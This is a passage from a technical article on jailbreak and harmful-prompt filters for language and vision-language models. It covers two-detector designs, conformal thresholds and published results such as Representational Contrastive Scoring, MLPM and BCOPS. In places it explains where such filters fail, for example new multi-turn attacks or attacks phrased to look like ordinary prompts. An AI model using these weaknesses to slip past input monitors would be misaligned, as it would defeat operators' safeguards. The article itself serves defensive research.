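the same difference can correspond to very different ratios. At distances (2, 1), the harmful density is 4.5 times the benign one, while at (10, 9) it is about 13,000 times as large. Both inputs have a difference of 1. The two detectors must also measure distance on comparable scales, or the one with larger numbers will dominate the difference. Separate thresholds avoid this, because each applies to only one detector's scores.

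### A two-way classifier for the overlap

The four-outcome rule also wastes some information. Suppose an input has d_b = 2.9 and d_h = 0.2. Both detectors accept it, so the rule abstains. But the input is at the edge of the benign region and near the centre of the harmful one, and its likelihood under the normal model is 66 times as high for the harmful class as for the benign class.

An operator can recover this information by adding a two-way classifier:

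1. If neither detector accepts the input, abstain and treat it as novel.
2. If exactly one detector accepts it, give that detector's verdict.
3. If both accept it, run the two-way classifier, and abstain only if its confidence is low.

The classifier is used only in regions where it has training examples from both classes, so its tendency to label regions with no training data does no harm. It can also use features that separate the two classes well but do little to describe either one. However, it adds a third model with its own threshold, and its mistakes turn some abstentions into wrong verdicts. It doesn't change how many inputs are classed as novel.

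### Representational Contrastive Scoring

In *Rethinking Jailbreak Detection of Large Vision Language Models with Representational Contrastive Scoring*, Hua, Li and colleagues (2026) use subtraction in a detector for models that accept both images and text. They fit the detector to the hidden state at the last token of the prompt, as Llorente-Saguer did with LatentBiopsy.

They first choose a layer. For this they use pairs of prompts with almost the same wording, such as one asking how to snipe the best deals on a shopping site and one asking how to snipe a person there. Since the topic and style match, any separation between the two groups is more likely to reflect harm. Each layer's score is the average of three measures:

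- the width of the widest gap that a linear support vector machine can place between the classes
- the silhouette score, which compares each prompt's average distance to its own class (a) with its average distance to the other (b) through (b − a) / max(a, b)
- the distance between the two class centres, divided by the average spread around them.

Hua and colleagues report a correlation above 0.8 between these geometric measures and how well a detector performs at each layer. The best layers in LLaVA, one of the models they tested, are near the middle.

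A small neural network g then reduces the hidden state from about 4,096 numbers to 256. Its training loss is L_dataset + 5·L_sep, where

L_dataset = Σ ‖g(xᵢ) − g(xⱼ)‖ over pairs from the same dataset + Σ max(0, m_d − ‖g(xᵢ) − g(xⱼ)‖) over pairs from different datasets,

L_sep = max(0, m_s − ‖μ_benign − μ_harmful‖).

The first term pulls prompts from the same dataset together and pushes different datasets at least m_d apart. The second pushes the centres of the two classes at least m_s apart.

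Let z be the resulting vector for a new prompt. Hua and colleagues offer two scores, and higher values mean "more likely harmful" in both. Mahalanobis Contrastive Detection (MCD) fits a mean and covariance matrix to each training dataset and compares the closest dataset of each class:

s(x) = min over benign datasets of D(z, μ_d, Σ_d) − min over harmful datasets of D(z, μ_d, Σ_d),

where D is the Mahalanobis distance. K-nearest Contrastive Detection (KCD) scales the vectors to length 1 and uses the 50th nearest example from each class:

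s(x) = ‖z − z₍₅₀₎ benign‖ − ‖z − z₍₅₀₎ harmful‖.

If the 50th nearest benign example is 0.9 away and the 50th nearest harmful one is 0.4 away, the score is 0.5.

Hua and colleagues set the threshold on held-out examples, choosing the value that maximises a weighted mix of F1 and balanced accuracy (the average of the true-positive rate and the share of benign inputs that pass). The detector has no abstain output, so it labels every input as either harmful or benign.

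They describe the score as an approximation of the log-likelihood ratio. Because both versions subtract plain distances, the approximation can be inaccurate when the score is not zero, as in the earlier example with (2, 1) and (10, 9).

### Evidence that a harmful-side detector helps

The evidence for adding harmful examples comes largely from a test of JailDAM, an earlier detector that trains an autoencoder to reconstruct only benign inputs and flags inputs with a large reconstruction error. Hua and colleagues trained it on 80% of MM-Vet, a benign set of questions about images, and tested it on the other 20% together with harmful prompts. They then added two unfamiliar benign sources, questions about medical images and text-only instructions.

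| Test | AUROC | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar benign inputs only | 0.913 | 94.9% | 97.6% |
| With unfamiliar benign inputs | 0.706 | 56.9% | 94.5% |

Some of the drop in precision is automatic, because adding benign inputs to a test creates more chances for false positives. The AUROC does not depend on the ratio of benign to harmful inputs, so its fall is better evidence that the detector separated the two classes less well. This happened because the medical questions looked slightly more anomalous than the attacks. The average reconstruction error was 0.099 for familiar benign inputs, 0.158 for harmful ones and 0.166 for the medical questions. A broader benign training set would probably have helped, since JailDAM's benign training data came from only one source.

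The original test appears easy for almost any benign-side detector. On a similar test with three sets of attacks, Hua and colleagues fitted a plain Mahalanobis distance to 414 MM-Vet prompts and got an AUROC of 0.994. The benign test prompts again came from MM-Vet, so the detector could have succeeded by recognising that dataset.

Their main benchmark is harder. The training set has 1,000 benign and 1,000 harmful prompts, and the test set has 1,000 benign and 900 harmful ones. Nearly all the test prompts come from sources missing from the training data. The exception is the jailbreak collection JailbreakV-28K, where they trained on two attack types and tested on a third, FigStep. The table gives averages over 20 runs for MCD and KCD, at the layer where MCD's AUROC is highest. Hua and colleagues built the "JailDAM with two autoencoders" version by training a second autoencoder on harmful data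 and subtracting the reconstruction errors.

| Detector | Screened model | TPR | FPR | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| JailDAM | any | 70.6% | 27.1% | 0.789 |
| JailDAM with two autoencoders | any | 93.4% | 24.4% | 0.915 |
| KCD | LLaVA | 94.1% | 10.1% | 0.977 |
| MCD | LLaVA | 97.2% | 15.2% | 0.986 |
| KCD | Qwen2.5-VL | 96.3% | 18.7% | 0.961 |
| MCD | Qwen2.5-VL | 98.2% | 24.2% | 0.981 |
| KCD | InternVL3 | 97.5% | 15.5% | 0.926 |
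| MCD | InternVL3 | 95.2% | 17.0% | 0.962 |

The two versions of JailDAM give the cleanest comparison because they differ mainly in the second autoencoder. Adding it raised the true-positive rate by 23 percentage points and lowered the false-positive rate by about 3, which is good evidence that a harmful-side model adds information that the benign-side model lacks. The high true-positive rates of KCD and MCD also suggest that they generalise to some unseen attacks, although FigStep supplies only 150 of the 900 harmful test prompts.

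The false-positive rates are still far too high for ordinary traffic. If 100 of 100,000 prompts were harmful, KCD on LLaVA would flag about 94 of them along with about 10,000 benign prompts. Hua and colleagues reply that an operator can set a stricter threshold, with a false-positive rate below 1%, but the AUROC near 0.99 that they cite doesn't show that detection would stay high there. If 1.4% of benign inputs scored above every harmful input and the rest scored below, the AUROC would be 0.986, but a filter limited to a 1% false-positive rate would catch nothing. The real scores are surely better than that, but finding out how much better would require measuring detection at a 1% false-positive rate.

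The false-positive rate also varies a lot between training runs. For KCD on LLaVA, it has a standard deviation of 6 percentage points, and the best run reached 1.7%. Hua and colleagues suspect that the projection causes this variation, as it has about a million parameters and was trained on only 2,000 examples.

### Where subtraction sends unfamiliar inputs

Hua and colleagues argue that taking the difference between an input's distances to the benign and harmful examples separates harmful inputs from those that are only unfamiliar. A question about a medical image is far from the benign examples but should also be far from the harmful ones, so the two distances largely cancel. This is an advantage over using a benign-side detector alone.

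The distances also cancel for a new kind of attack that is equally far from both classes, so the detector may pass it. Hua and colleagues tested KCD and MCD on SafeMTData, a set of multi-turn attacks in which each request seems harmless at first. Both methods failed to detect these attacks without training examples, but detection improved greatly with 5 to 10 examples. Adding a few examples of a new attack therefore seems very worthwhile, but someone has to notice the attack first. The four-outcome rule would help someone notice it only if the benign-side detector rejected the attack, which is doubtful for conversations that start out looking ordinary.

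An operator could turn either score into the four-outcome rule by thresholding the two distances separately. However, the projection is trained only to separate known datasets, so it may discard the feature that makes a new input unusual and place that input inside a familiar cluster. An additional detector on the original hidden state would avoid this. On LLaVA, removing the projection lowers KCD's AUROC only from 0.977 to 0.961, so the original hidden state contains most of the useful information. The drop is larger on InternVL3, from 0.930 to 0.846 at the layer tested.

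### Prototypes that share one covariance matrix

Chrabąszcz and colleagues' filter, the Multi-Layer Prototype Moderator (MLPM), is even closer to an ordinary two-way classifier. At each layer it stores the average hidden state of the safe prompts and of the harmful prompts, which serve as prototypes, and measures a new prompt's Mahalanobis distance to each. Both distances use the same covariance matrix Σ. For a hidden state v, the difference between the squared distances is

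(v − μ_b)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (v − μ_b) − (v − μ_h)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (v − μ_h) = 2(μ_h − μ_b)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ v + constant.

The quadratic terms cancel, leaving a weighted sum of the coordinates of v, so the boundary between the classes is a plane. A hidden state can move any distance parallel to that plane without changing the score. The filter therefore cannot use the score to identify novel inputs, although the two distances used to compute it would identify them.

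MLPM converts each layer's comparison into a probability of harm, then combines these in a weighted final probability. A penalty during training sets many of the weights to zero. Chrabąszcz and colleagues suggest that several layers together can classify inputs that look ambiguous at any single layer. Their results support this modestly. Using several layers instead of only the last raises the average F1 by 0.6 to 3.4 points, depending on the model, while replacing Euclidean with Mahalanobis distance at the last layer raises it by 6 to 10.

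MLPM does well as a two-way filter. Its average F1 over eight benchmarks is between 86% and 90% on four language models, compared with 89% for WildGuard, the best specialised safety model tested. It remains competitive when trained on as few as 1,000 examples and adds almost no computation. An operator who already runs it could add separate thresholds on the two distances with little extra work, but these benchmarks don't measure how many inputs would then count as novel.

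### A dual detector that gave no verdicts

Chudasama, Palmieri and colleagues (2026), in *When "Benign" Is Unverified*, tested a system with a separate output for inputs that neither detector recognises. The system looks for malware in snapshots of a Windows computer's memory, after converting each snapshot into a graph of processes, files and network connections. One neural network, trained on snapshots labelled as malware, gives a similarity score m between 0 and 1. A second, trained on snapshots labelled benign, gives a score b in the same range. If both scores fall below a fixed floor, the system reports an "anomalous unknown".

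For other snapshots, it computes

s = 0.35p + 0.40d + 0.25r,

where p is a two-way classifier's probability of malware, d increases with m − b, and r is a risk score from fixed rules. The system calls the snapshot malicious if s is at least 0.65 and benign if s is below 0.40, and asks an analyst to review anything in between. Extra checks, called gates, can also demand a review, for example if m and b are close or the classifier's predictions are unstable.

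The system gave no verdict on any of the 43 snapshots. It sent 42 of them (97.7%) to an analyst and called the other an anomalous unknown. It still gave no verdict on any snapshot when all its gates were switched off. It sent 41 (95.3%) to review because their combined scores fell in the middle band, and called the other two anomalous unknowns.

The malware score m and the benign score b measured almost the same thing. They differed by less than 0.05 on 30 of the 43 snapshots, with medians of 0.636 for m and 0.646 for b. Their rank correlation was 0.72, so a snapshot that resembled the malware examples usually resembled the benign ones too. Neither m − b (AUROC 0.60) nor m alone (0.59) did much better than chance. In terms of the four-outcome rule, most snapshots seem to have been ambiguous (matching both classes) rather than novel (matching neither).

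Chudasama and colleagues trace the problem to the benign class. The dataset pairs each infected snapshot with a control from the same computer setup, but no independent check established that the controls were clean. Their fixed rules flagged all 18 benign-labelled snapshots. In the 15 matched pairs, the controls averaged slightly more suspected code injections than the infected snapshots (11.7 against 10.9). The benign-side network therefore learned from examples that closely resemble the malware class. Chudasama and colleagues stress that this does not show the controls were infected, because security software can trigger the same rules. The small training sets may also have contributed, since only 25 malware and 18 benign snapshots were available in total.

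An operator who treats unreviewed user prompts as benign could create the same kind of overlap. Comparing the two detectors' scores on held-out prompts would reveal the overlap before deployment. If the detectors have learned different regions, most benign prompts should score well on the benign-side detector and badly on the harmful-side detector, and most harmful prompts should do the reverse.

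A dataset can also have the opposite fault. Chudasama and colleagues trained ordinary two-way classifiers on CIC-MalMem-2022, a much larger collection of 58,596 memory records. Without any gates, the combined classifiers gave a verdict on 99.9% of the records, and 99.9% of those verdicts matched the label. But the average number of code libraries loaded per process separates the two classes almost perfectly on its own, with an AUROC of 0.997, apparently because the benign records come from busier computers than the infected ones. The classifiers rarely needed to abstain because they could tell the computers apart without detecting the malware.

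## Calibrating when to accept, reject and abstain

The four-outcome rule needs a threshold for each detector. With conformal prediction, the operator can set both thresholds so that the filter's two main error rates stay below limits chosen in advance. The method works with any of the scores described so far and assumes nothing about the shape of either class.

### A p-value for each class

1. Split the benign examples at random into a fitting set and a calibration set. Do the same with the harmful examples.
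2. Fit each detector to its own class's fitting set.
3. Score each calibration set with the detector for that class. Higher scores mean less typical.
4. Score a new input with both detectors and compute a conformal p-value for each class.
5. Accept the input into a class if its p-value exceeds α, the rejection rate chosen for that class.

If class c has n calibration examples, a new input with score s has the p-value

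p_c = (1 + number of calibration scores that are at least s) / (n + 1).

A low p-value means that hardly any of the class's own examples look as odd as the new input. The table shows four prompts to a cooking assistant, each compared with 999 benign and 199 harmful calibration examples. The operator set α to 1% for the benign class and 5% for the harmful class.

| Prompt | Benign scores at least as high | p_benign | Harmful scores at least as high | p_harmful | Outcome |
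|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| how to replace butter | 412 | 0.413 | 0 | 0.005 | benign |
| known jailbreak template | 0 | 0.001 | 131 | 0.660 | harmful |
| which cleaners are dangerous to mix | 87 | 0.088 | 23 | 0.120 | ambiguous |
| first question about wine | 4 | 0.005 | 0 | 0.005 | novel |

As with the ν-property, the fitting examples are no guide to the rejection rate on new prompts, so they cannot double as calibration examples.

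The method relies on exchangeability, which means that every ordering of the calibration examples and the new input is equally likely. Independent draws from one distribution satisfy this, but attackers can break it by choosing their inputs. Under exchangeability, the new input's score is equally likely to take any of the n + 1 places in the ranking. The detector rejects the input only if it is among the highest ⌊α(n + 1)⌋ scores, where the brackets mean rounding down. So for a new member of the class,

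P(p_c ≤ α) ≤ ⌊α(n + 1)⌋ / (n + 1) ≤ α.

Calibrating on both classes together would give a much weaker result when one class is rare. *Least Ambiguous Set-Valued Classifiers with Bounded Error Levels* (Sadinle, Lei and Wasserman, 2016) gives an example in which one class makes up 95% of the data. Both classes are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1, centred at −1 and 1. A rule that includes the right label for 96% of all inputs can do so for 99% of the common class and only 32% of the rare one. If the rare class were harmful prompts, the filter would miss most of them and still meet its overall target.

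### Two error bounds

The filter blocks an input only if the benign-side detector rejects it and the harmful-side detector accepts it. The probability that both happen cannot exceed the probability of the first, so for a benign input

P(blocked | benign) ≤ P(p_benign ≤ α_benign | benign) ≤ α_benign.

Passing an input likewise requires a rejection by the harmful-side detector, so

P(passed | harmful) ≤ P(p_harmful ≤ α_harmful | harmful) ≤ α_harmful.

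The false-positive rate is therefore at most α_benign and the miss rate at most α_harmful. These bounds hold however badly the detectors fit.

The actual error rates may be much lower. Suppose the benign-side detector rejects 1% of benign prompts, and the harmful-side detector accepts a tenth of those. The filter then blocks 0.1% of benign prompts and treats the other 0.9% as novel. Both verdicts require the benign-side detector to reject the input, so at most α_benign of benign inputs are either blocked or treated as novel. An operator who also blocked every novel input would still have a false-positive rate of at most 1%.

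Adding the two-way classifier described earlier for ambiguous inputs weakens both bounds. The classifier can block a benign prompt that both detectors accepted, and the p-values don't limit how often this happens. The operator would need separate held-out data to measure that rate.

### What the bounds leave open

A useless filter can satisfy both bounds. Suppose the two detectors give every input independent random scores, and α is 1% for both classes. Each detector accepts 99% of inputs, so the filter labels about 98% ambiguous (0.99 × 0.99), passes 0.99%, blocks 0.99% and labels 0.01% novel. The false-positive rate and the miss rate are both 0.99%, within the 1% bounds, but the filter abstains on nearly every input.

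The few verdicts it does give are also no better than a coin toss. Hallberg Szabadváry and colleagues derive a formula for the error rate among the accepted predictions that makes this explicit. They count an error whenever the set of accepted labels lacks the true one. This always happens if the set is empty and never happens if it holds both labels. If ε is the overall probability of such an error, the share of single-label verdicts that are wrong is

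(ε − P(empty set)) / P(single label).

For the random detectors this is (0.01 − 0.0001) / 0.0198, or 50%.

An operator can also estimate the error rate among single-label verdicts from a batch of unlabelled traffic. Suppose ε = 1% and 10,000 inputs produce 40 empty sets and 2,000 single-label verdicts. About 100 errors are expected, and the empty sets account for 40 of them. The other 60 must be among the single-label verdicts, so about 3% of those are wrong. If the batch produced 300 empty sets instead, the estimate would be negative. The two known classes should produce no more than about 100 empty sets, so the operator could infer that the traffic contains something new or that one of the known classes has changed.

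Neither bound applies to inputs from a third distribution. A new attack phrased like an ordinary recipe question could pass every time, even with α_harmful set to 1%, because that limit covers only inputs drawn from the same distribution as the harmful calibration examples. A new legitimate use could likewise be blocked or sent to review every time.

The bounds also hold only on average over a whole class. If 5% of a cooking assistant's benign prompts are in Japanese, the benign-side detector could reject a fifth of them and none of the others, and still have an overall rejection rate of 1%. Calibrating each language separately fixes this, but each language then needs enough examples of its own. This approach cannot extend to every individual input. Sadinle and colleagues point out that a method that guaranteed coverage at every point of a continuous feature space, for any distribution, would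 have to list every label every time.

### How many calibration examples are enough

With n calibration examples, the smallest possible p-value is 1/(n + 1). For n = 199 that is 0.005, so a detector with α = 0.1% accepts every input. If this is the benign-side detector, the filter has a false-positive rate of zero but blocks no attacks, because blocking requires this detector to reject the input. Using α = 0.1% requires at least 999 calibration examples.

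Even with enough examples to reject something, the rejection rate depends on which ones happen to be in the calibration set. With n = 999 and α = 1%, the detector rejects any input that scores above the tenth-highest calibration score. The share of new inputs above that point is the realised rejection rate. If the scores are continuous, the share of the class that scores above a randomly drawn example is uniform between 0 and 1. The realised rate is then the tenth-smallest of 999 independent uniform values, which follows a Beta(10, 990) distribution. Its mean is 1%, and its standard deviation is

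√( 10 × 990 / (1000² × 1001) ) ≈ 0.0031,

or about 0.3 percentage points. In about 90% of calibrations the realised rate falls between 0.5% and 1.6%. It exceeds 1% in 46% of them.

The general distribution is Beta(k, n + 1 − k), where k = ⌊α(n + 1)⌋. The table gives its standard deviation for several sample sizes.

| Calibration examples | Smallest p-value | Spread at α = 1% | Spread at α = 0.1% |
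|---|---|---|---|
| 99 | 0.01 | 0.99 points | rejects nothing |
| 199 | 0.005 | 0.70 points | rejects nothing |
| 999 | 0.001 | 0.31 points | 0.10 points |
| 9,999 | 0.0001 | 0.10 points | 0.03 points |

The bound of α therefore holds on average over possible calibration sets, while an operator usually has only one. An operator who needs to be confident about that set can choose a smaller α. With 999 examples and α = 0.5%, the chance that the true rejection rate exceeds 1% falls to about 3%.

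Benign traffic can supply 10,000 examples, but harmful examples are harder to find, and many may be variants of the same attack. If 1,000 harmful prompts come from 50 templates, the threshold may be about as uncertain as one based on 50 independent examples. The operator could allow for this by putting all prompts from a template in either the fitting set or the calibration set, and by choosing a larger α_harmful.

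### Which scores leave the set empty far from the data

Conformal calibration controls how often a detector rejects inputs from its own class. The choice of score determines whether it also rejects unfamiliar inputs. Early work on conformal calibration used scores that do not detect novelty, and treated empty prediction sets as a problem.

According to Sadinle and colleagues, Lei (2014) looked for two regions, one for each class, that overlap as little as possible. Each region had to contain a chosen share of its class, and together they had to cover the whole feature space. Every input therefore received at least one label, so a request in cipher could be labelled benign, harmful or both, but the method could not mark it as matching neither class.

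Sadinle and colleagues extended the idea to more than two classes and dropped the requirement that every input receive a label. Their method minimises the average number of labels per input while keeping each class's error rate within its own limit. The best solution includes label y whenever P(y | x) ≥ t_y, with each threshold t_y chosen to meet that class's limit. In an example with three overlapping classes, some inputs receive no label at an error limit of 20%, fewer at 10%, and none at 5%.

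"Least Ambiguous Set-Valued Classifiers with Bounded Error Levels" offers two ways to remove empty label sets. One uses an ordinary classifier to fill in the missing label, and the other lowers the thresholds until every input has at least one label. Removing empty sets makes sense here because the score is the estimated probability of each class. If both thresholds are 0.6, an input with a 50% probability of harm gets no label, since neither class reaches 0.6. The empty set indicates that the input is ambiguous, and labelling it as novel would send it to the wrong fallback.

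Hechtlinger, Póczos and Wasserman (2018), in *Cautious Deep Learning*, criticise such scores for this reason and instead use the density of each class, p(x | y). For each class, they estimate the density on one part of its data and set the threshold on the rest. This extends the four-outcome rule to any number of classes. An input far from all the training data has a low density under every class, so its prediction set is empty. An operator can add or remove a class without refitting the others.

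Hechtlinger and colleagues observe that only the order in which the density estimate ranks inputs matters, so the estimate does not have to be accurate. For speed, they recommend replacing it with the distance to the k-th nearest neighbour.

They tested the method on ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, using 2,048 features from a neural network. With α = 1%, it returned an empty set for all 100 images of random noise. This is a good result, but noise is very unlike a photograph. The other examples needed much larger values of α. The method returned an empty set for all 11 abstract paintings by Jackson Pollock at α = 50%, and for a photograph of a boxing match at 55%. At those settings it also rejects about half of each class's genuine images. An operator who can tolerate rejecting only 1% of benign prompts should not expect these results to carry over to moderately unusual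 attacks.

### BCOPS: learning from the unlabelled traffic

Fitting each class separately discards information about what distinguishes the classes. *Prediction and outlier detection in classification problems* (Guan and Tibshirani, 2019) illustrates this with two classes that differ in only one of ten features. A density estimate for each class mostly reflects the nine features that don't help, so it accepts many inputs into both classes.

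Their method, BCOPS (balanced and conformal optimized prediction sets), also uses the unlabelled inputs that the system has to classify:

1. Split both the labelled training data and the unlabelled batch into halves.
2. For each class k, use the first halves to train an ordinary classifier that separates the examples of class k from the batch.
3. Use its output to score the inputs in the second half of the batch, and compute p-values by comparison with class k's examples in the second half of the training data.
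4. Swap the halves and repeat, so that every input in the batch gets a p-value for each class.

The classifier's output estimates

v_k(x) = f_k(x) / (f_k(x) + f_batch(x)),

where f_k is the density of class k and f_batch the density of the batch. A low value means that the batch contains more inputs of this kind than class k would explain. Guan and Tibshirani show that ranking inputs by v_k gives the fewest wrong labels on the batch for a given limit on rejecting each known class.

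They compared three scores in a simulation with 1,000 training examples from two classes and α = 5%. The batch had 500 inputs from each class and 500 outliers, which resembled the first class except for a shift in one feature. The "in-sample ratio" compares each class with the training data as a whole, as an ordinary classifier does. An input counts as correctly labelled only if it receives the right label and no other.

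| Score | Abstention on outliers | Correct single label on known classes | Coverage of class 1 | Coverage of class 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Density of each class | 46% | 57% | 96% | 97% |
| In-sample ratio | 20% | 94% | 94% | 95% |
| BCOPS | 84% | 95% | 96% | 97% |

All three methods include the true label about 95% of the time, as designed, but they differ greatly in usefulness. The in-sample ratio relies on the feature that separates the two classes, so it misses the outliers, which differ in another feature. BCOPS detects them because the batch contains a large cluster that fits neither class.

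A third of the batch was outliers, which probably helped BCOPS a lot. Suppose a region has no harmful training examples, and a new attack is 100 times as dense there as the benign class. If the batch has equal shares of benign, harmful and new inputs, v_benign is 0.03 in that region and 0.75 for typical benign inputs. If the new attack makes up only 0.1% of the batch and the two known classes share the rest equally, the values are 0.63 and 0.67. A classifier trained on a finite batch would struggle to detect such a small difference. Like T3's batch-dependent features, BCOPS therefore seems better suited to detecting a wave of new attacks than a single one.

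Guan and Tibshirani trained on handwritten digits 0 to 5 and tested on 0 to 9. BCOPS handled the unseen digits best but did slightly worse than the in-sample ratio on the familiar ones. They also used a 1999 dataset of network connections in which some types of intrusion appeared only in the test data and made up about 3.5% of roughly 180,000 connections. With α = 0.05%, BCOPS abstained on an estimated 95% of these new intrusions, and its estimated accuracy on the known classes stayed close to 100%.

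They obtain such estimates without labels for the outliers. Suppose the method estimates that 9,500 of 10,000 inputs come from known classes, and inputs from those classes produce empty sets 1% of the time. They would then account for 95 empty sets. If the batch has 395, the other 300 must come from the 500 outliers, so the abstention rate on outliers is 60%. The method estimates the number of outliers by assuming that there are none in the regions where a known class is densest. This assumption is reasonable for unusual intrusions, but not for attacks designed to resemble ordinary prompts.

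BCOPS needs the batch before it can label anything, which is a problem for a filter that has to answer immediately. An operator could train the classifiers on yesterday's traffic and use their scores today. The per-class bounds would still hold if the calibration examples were not used to train the classifiers and were exchangeable with today's inputs, but yesterday's batch would not help detect an attack that first appears today.

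### Mislabelled calibration examples

Barreto de Farias and de Castro (2025), in *Effects of label noise on the classification of outlier observations*, replaced a growing share of BCOPS's training labels with random ones. They tested this on Guan and Tibshirani's simulation, another simulation with ten classes, and handwritten digits. BCOPS's prediction sets still contained the true label about as often as intended, up to roughly 40% noise in the first simulation and at almost all noise levels on the other two datasets. But the abstention rate on outliers fell markedly within the first 10% of noise on all three datasets, then recovered at higher levels. They suggest that BCOPS may have kept its coverage by including most or all labels in its sets.

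A few wrong labels can make a safety filter call most benign prompts ambiguous. Suppose 5% of the harmful calibration examples are actually benign, and α_harmful is 1%. The harmful-class detector may reject only 1% of the calibration set, so it has to accept at least four fifths of the mislabelled prompts. If those are typical of benign traffic, it will accept about 80% of all benign prompts as harmful. With α_benign also at 1%, the filter would call at least 79% of benign prompts ambiguous while still satisfying both error bounds, whichever score it uses.

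Real labelling errors are probably less damaging, because annotators are more likely to mislabel borderline prompts than ones about butter substitutions. Still, an operator should set α_harmful no lower than the share of harmful examples likely to be mislabelled. With α_harmful at 6% in this example, the detector could reject all the mislabelled prompts.

### Setting thresholds from a rejection budget

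Malware researchers have used similar p-values for a different purpose, to detect when a classifier has become outdated. *Transcend* (Jordaney, Sharad and colleagues, 2017) introduced a system that compares new programs with the training data, and tested it on Android and Windows malware. *Transcending Transcend* (Barbero, Pendlebury and colleagues, 2020) introduced Transcendent, a much faster successor that keeps the same approach.

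Both systems use an existing classifier to label each app as benign or malicious. They compute a p-value only for the predicted class, and reject the prediction if the p-value is below that class's threshold. Rejected apps go into quarantine for further analysis. Each app therefore ends up as benign, malicious or rejected, and neither system distinguishes novel apps from ambiguous ones.

Barbero and colleagues try random pairs of thresholds on the calibration data instead of fixing α in advance. Among the pairs that reject less than 15% of the data, they keep the one with the highest F1 on accepted predictions. An operator with few reviewers may find a limit on rejections more natural than a limit on errors. But searching over many thresholds can overfit the calibration set, so the operator would need fresh examples to measure the chosen pair's error rates.

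The original Transcend was slow because it retrained the classifier once for every training example. Barbero and colleagues estimate that this would take 1.9 years of processor time on their data. They tested three faster versions:

- **Approximate:** split the training data into ten parts, retrain the classifier without each part in turn, and pool the resulting p-values.
- **Single split:** set aside one calibration set, as in the procedure at the start of this section.
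- **Cross-conformal:** keep all ten classifiers, each with its own calibration set, and accept a prediction if more than half of them accept it.

They trained the system on Android apps from 2014 and tested it on apps from the next 48 months. The dataset had about 233,000 benign apps and 26,000 malicious ones. The table gives the F1 score over the whole test period, with malware as the positive class.

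| Version | Processor time | No rejection | Accepted apps | Rejected apps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Approximate | 46 hours | 0.48 | 0.83 | 0.00 |
| Single split | 12 hours | 0.44 | 0.76 | 0.00 |
| Cross-conformal | about 36 hours | 0.48 | 0.95 | 0.06 |

Setting thresholds on the classifier's own probabilities worked much worse than using p-values. The F1 for accepted apps was at most 0.53, and the rejected apps had an F1 above 0.4, so the system discarded many correct detections.

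For the first two versions, Barbero and colleagues conclude from the F1 of zero that the classifier would have mislabelled every rejected app. This is true of the rejected malware, but F1 doesn't count benign apps that the classifier correctly labels benign, so the system could reject thousands of those and still have an F1 of zero. The figures therefore show that the system rarely rejected malware the classifier had correctly detected, but not how many benign apps it quarantined unnecessarily.

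The rejection rate started near the budget and rose each year as the malware changed. On average the system rejected about 26 apps a day, versus the 20 implied by the 15% budget, so the budget held only for data like the calibration set. Barbero and colleagues consider this increase desirable because the system would otherwise accept more wrong predictions, and they recommend treating a rising rejection rate as a signal to retrain. They also tried the opposite approach, choosing the lowest rejection rate that kept F1 at 0.8 or more on the calibration data. Rejections then stayed below 10%, but the F1 of accepted apps fell over time.

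These results may depend on malware changing gradually. Barbero and colleagues illustrate the method with a linear support vector machine, scoring an app by its distance from the decision boundary and treating the closest apps as the least typical. An app unlike anything in the training data therefore gets a high p-value if it lies far from the boundary. Barbero and colleagues also list scores that would avoid this problem, such as the distance from the class centre. A safety filter that has to recognise entirely new inputs would need one of those scores.

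## What a lower false-positive rate costs in abstentions

An operator can usually lower a filter's false-positive rate by letting it abstain more often. The number of extra abstentions depends on how much the harmful and benign classes overlap and on which detector's threshold the operator moves.

### Two overlapping classes

Suppose each prompt has a single score. Both classes have normally distributed scores with standard deviation 1, with a mean of 0 for benign prompts and 3 for harmful ones. Each detector accepts the central 95% of its own class's scores, so the benign-side detector accepts scores from −1.96 to 1.96 and the harmful-side detector accepts scores from 1.04 to 4.96.

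| Score | Outcome | Benign prompts | Harmful prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| below −1.96 | novel | 2.5% | almost none |
| −1.96 to 1.04 | pass | 82.6% | 2.5% |
| 1.04 to 1.96 | ambiguous | 12.4% | 12.4% |
| 1.96 to 4.96 | block | 2.5% | 82.6% |
| above 4.96 | novel | almost none | 2.5% |

The false-positive rate and the miss rate are both 2.5%, and the filter abstains on 14.9% of each class. If each detector accepts 99% of its class instead, both error rates fall to 0.5% and abstention rises to 33.6%. At 99.9%, the error rates are 0.05% and the filter abstains on 61.4% of prompts.

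All the extra abstentions are on ambiguous prompts, which fall inside both regions. Widening each region to hold 99% of its class instead of 95% raises the share of ambiguous prompts from 12.4% to 33.1% of each class. The share of novel prompts, which fall outside both regions, drops from 2.5% to 0.5%. If each region holds only 86.6% of its class, the regions no longer overlap and the filter abstains only on novel prompts, which are 6.7% of each class, but it also blocks 6.7% of benign prompts.

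### Moving one threshold at a time

Suppose the filter receives 100,000 prompts, of which 1,000 are harmful. The next table adds two settings in which only one detector accepts 99% of its class. The review queue contains every prompt on which the filter abstains.

| Benign-side accepts | Harmful-side accepts | FPR | Miss rate | Benign abstained | Harmful abstained | Blocked | Precision | Review queue |
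|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 95% | 2.5% | 2.5% | 14.9% | 14.9% | 3,301 | 25% | 14,916 |
| 99% | 95% | 0.5% | 2.5% | 14.9% | 33.6% | 1,134 | 56% | 15,103 |
| 95% | 99% | 2.5% | 0.5% | 33.6% | 14.9% | 3,321 | 25% | 33,385 |
| 99% | 99% | 0.5% | 0.5% | 33.6% | 33.6% | 1,154 | 57% | 33,572 |

In the first row, the filter blocks 826 harmful prompts and 2,475 benign ones. Reviewers get 14,916 prompts, of which 149 (1%) are harmful. This is the same share as in the raw traffic, so the filter has not made harmful prompts any easier for reviewers to find.

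Loosening only the benign-side detector removes 80% of the wrongly blocked prompts and adds 187 prompts to the queue. Benign prompts with scores between 1.96 and 2.58 change from blocked to ambiguous, which adds 2 percentage points to benign abstention. But those between −2.58 and −1.96 change from novel to passed, which removes 2 points. The two effects cancel because the benign region is symmetric. Whatever the region's shape, loosening this detector can't raise benign abstention by more than it lowers the false-positive rate, since the only new benign abstentions are prompts that the filter used to block.

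The drawback is that the filter now sends the 18.7% of harmful prompts that score between 1.96 and 2.58 to review, when it used to block them. This adds few items to the queue because harmful prompts are rare, but how each one is handled now depends on the fallback.

Lowering the miss rate fills the queue. To catch more low-scoring harmful prompts, the harmful-side detector must accept scores down to 0.42, where benign prompts are common. An operator who mainly wants fewer false positives should therefore loosen the benign-side detector first and leave the harmful-side detector unchanged.

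### Error rates after the fallback

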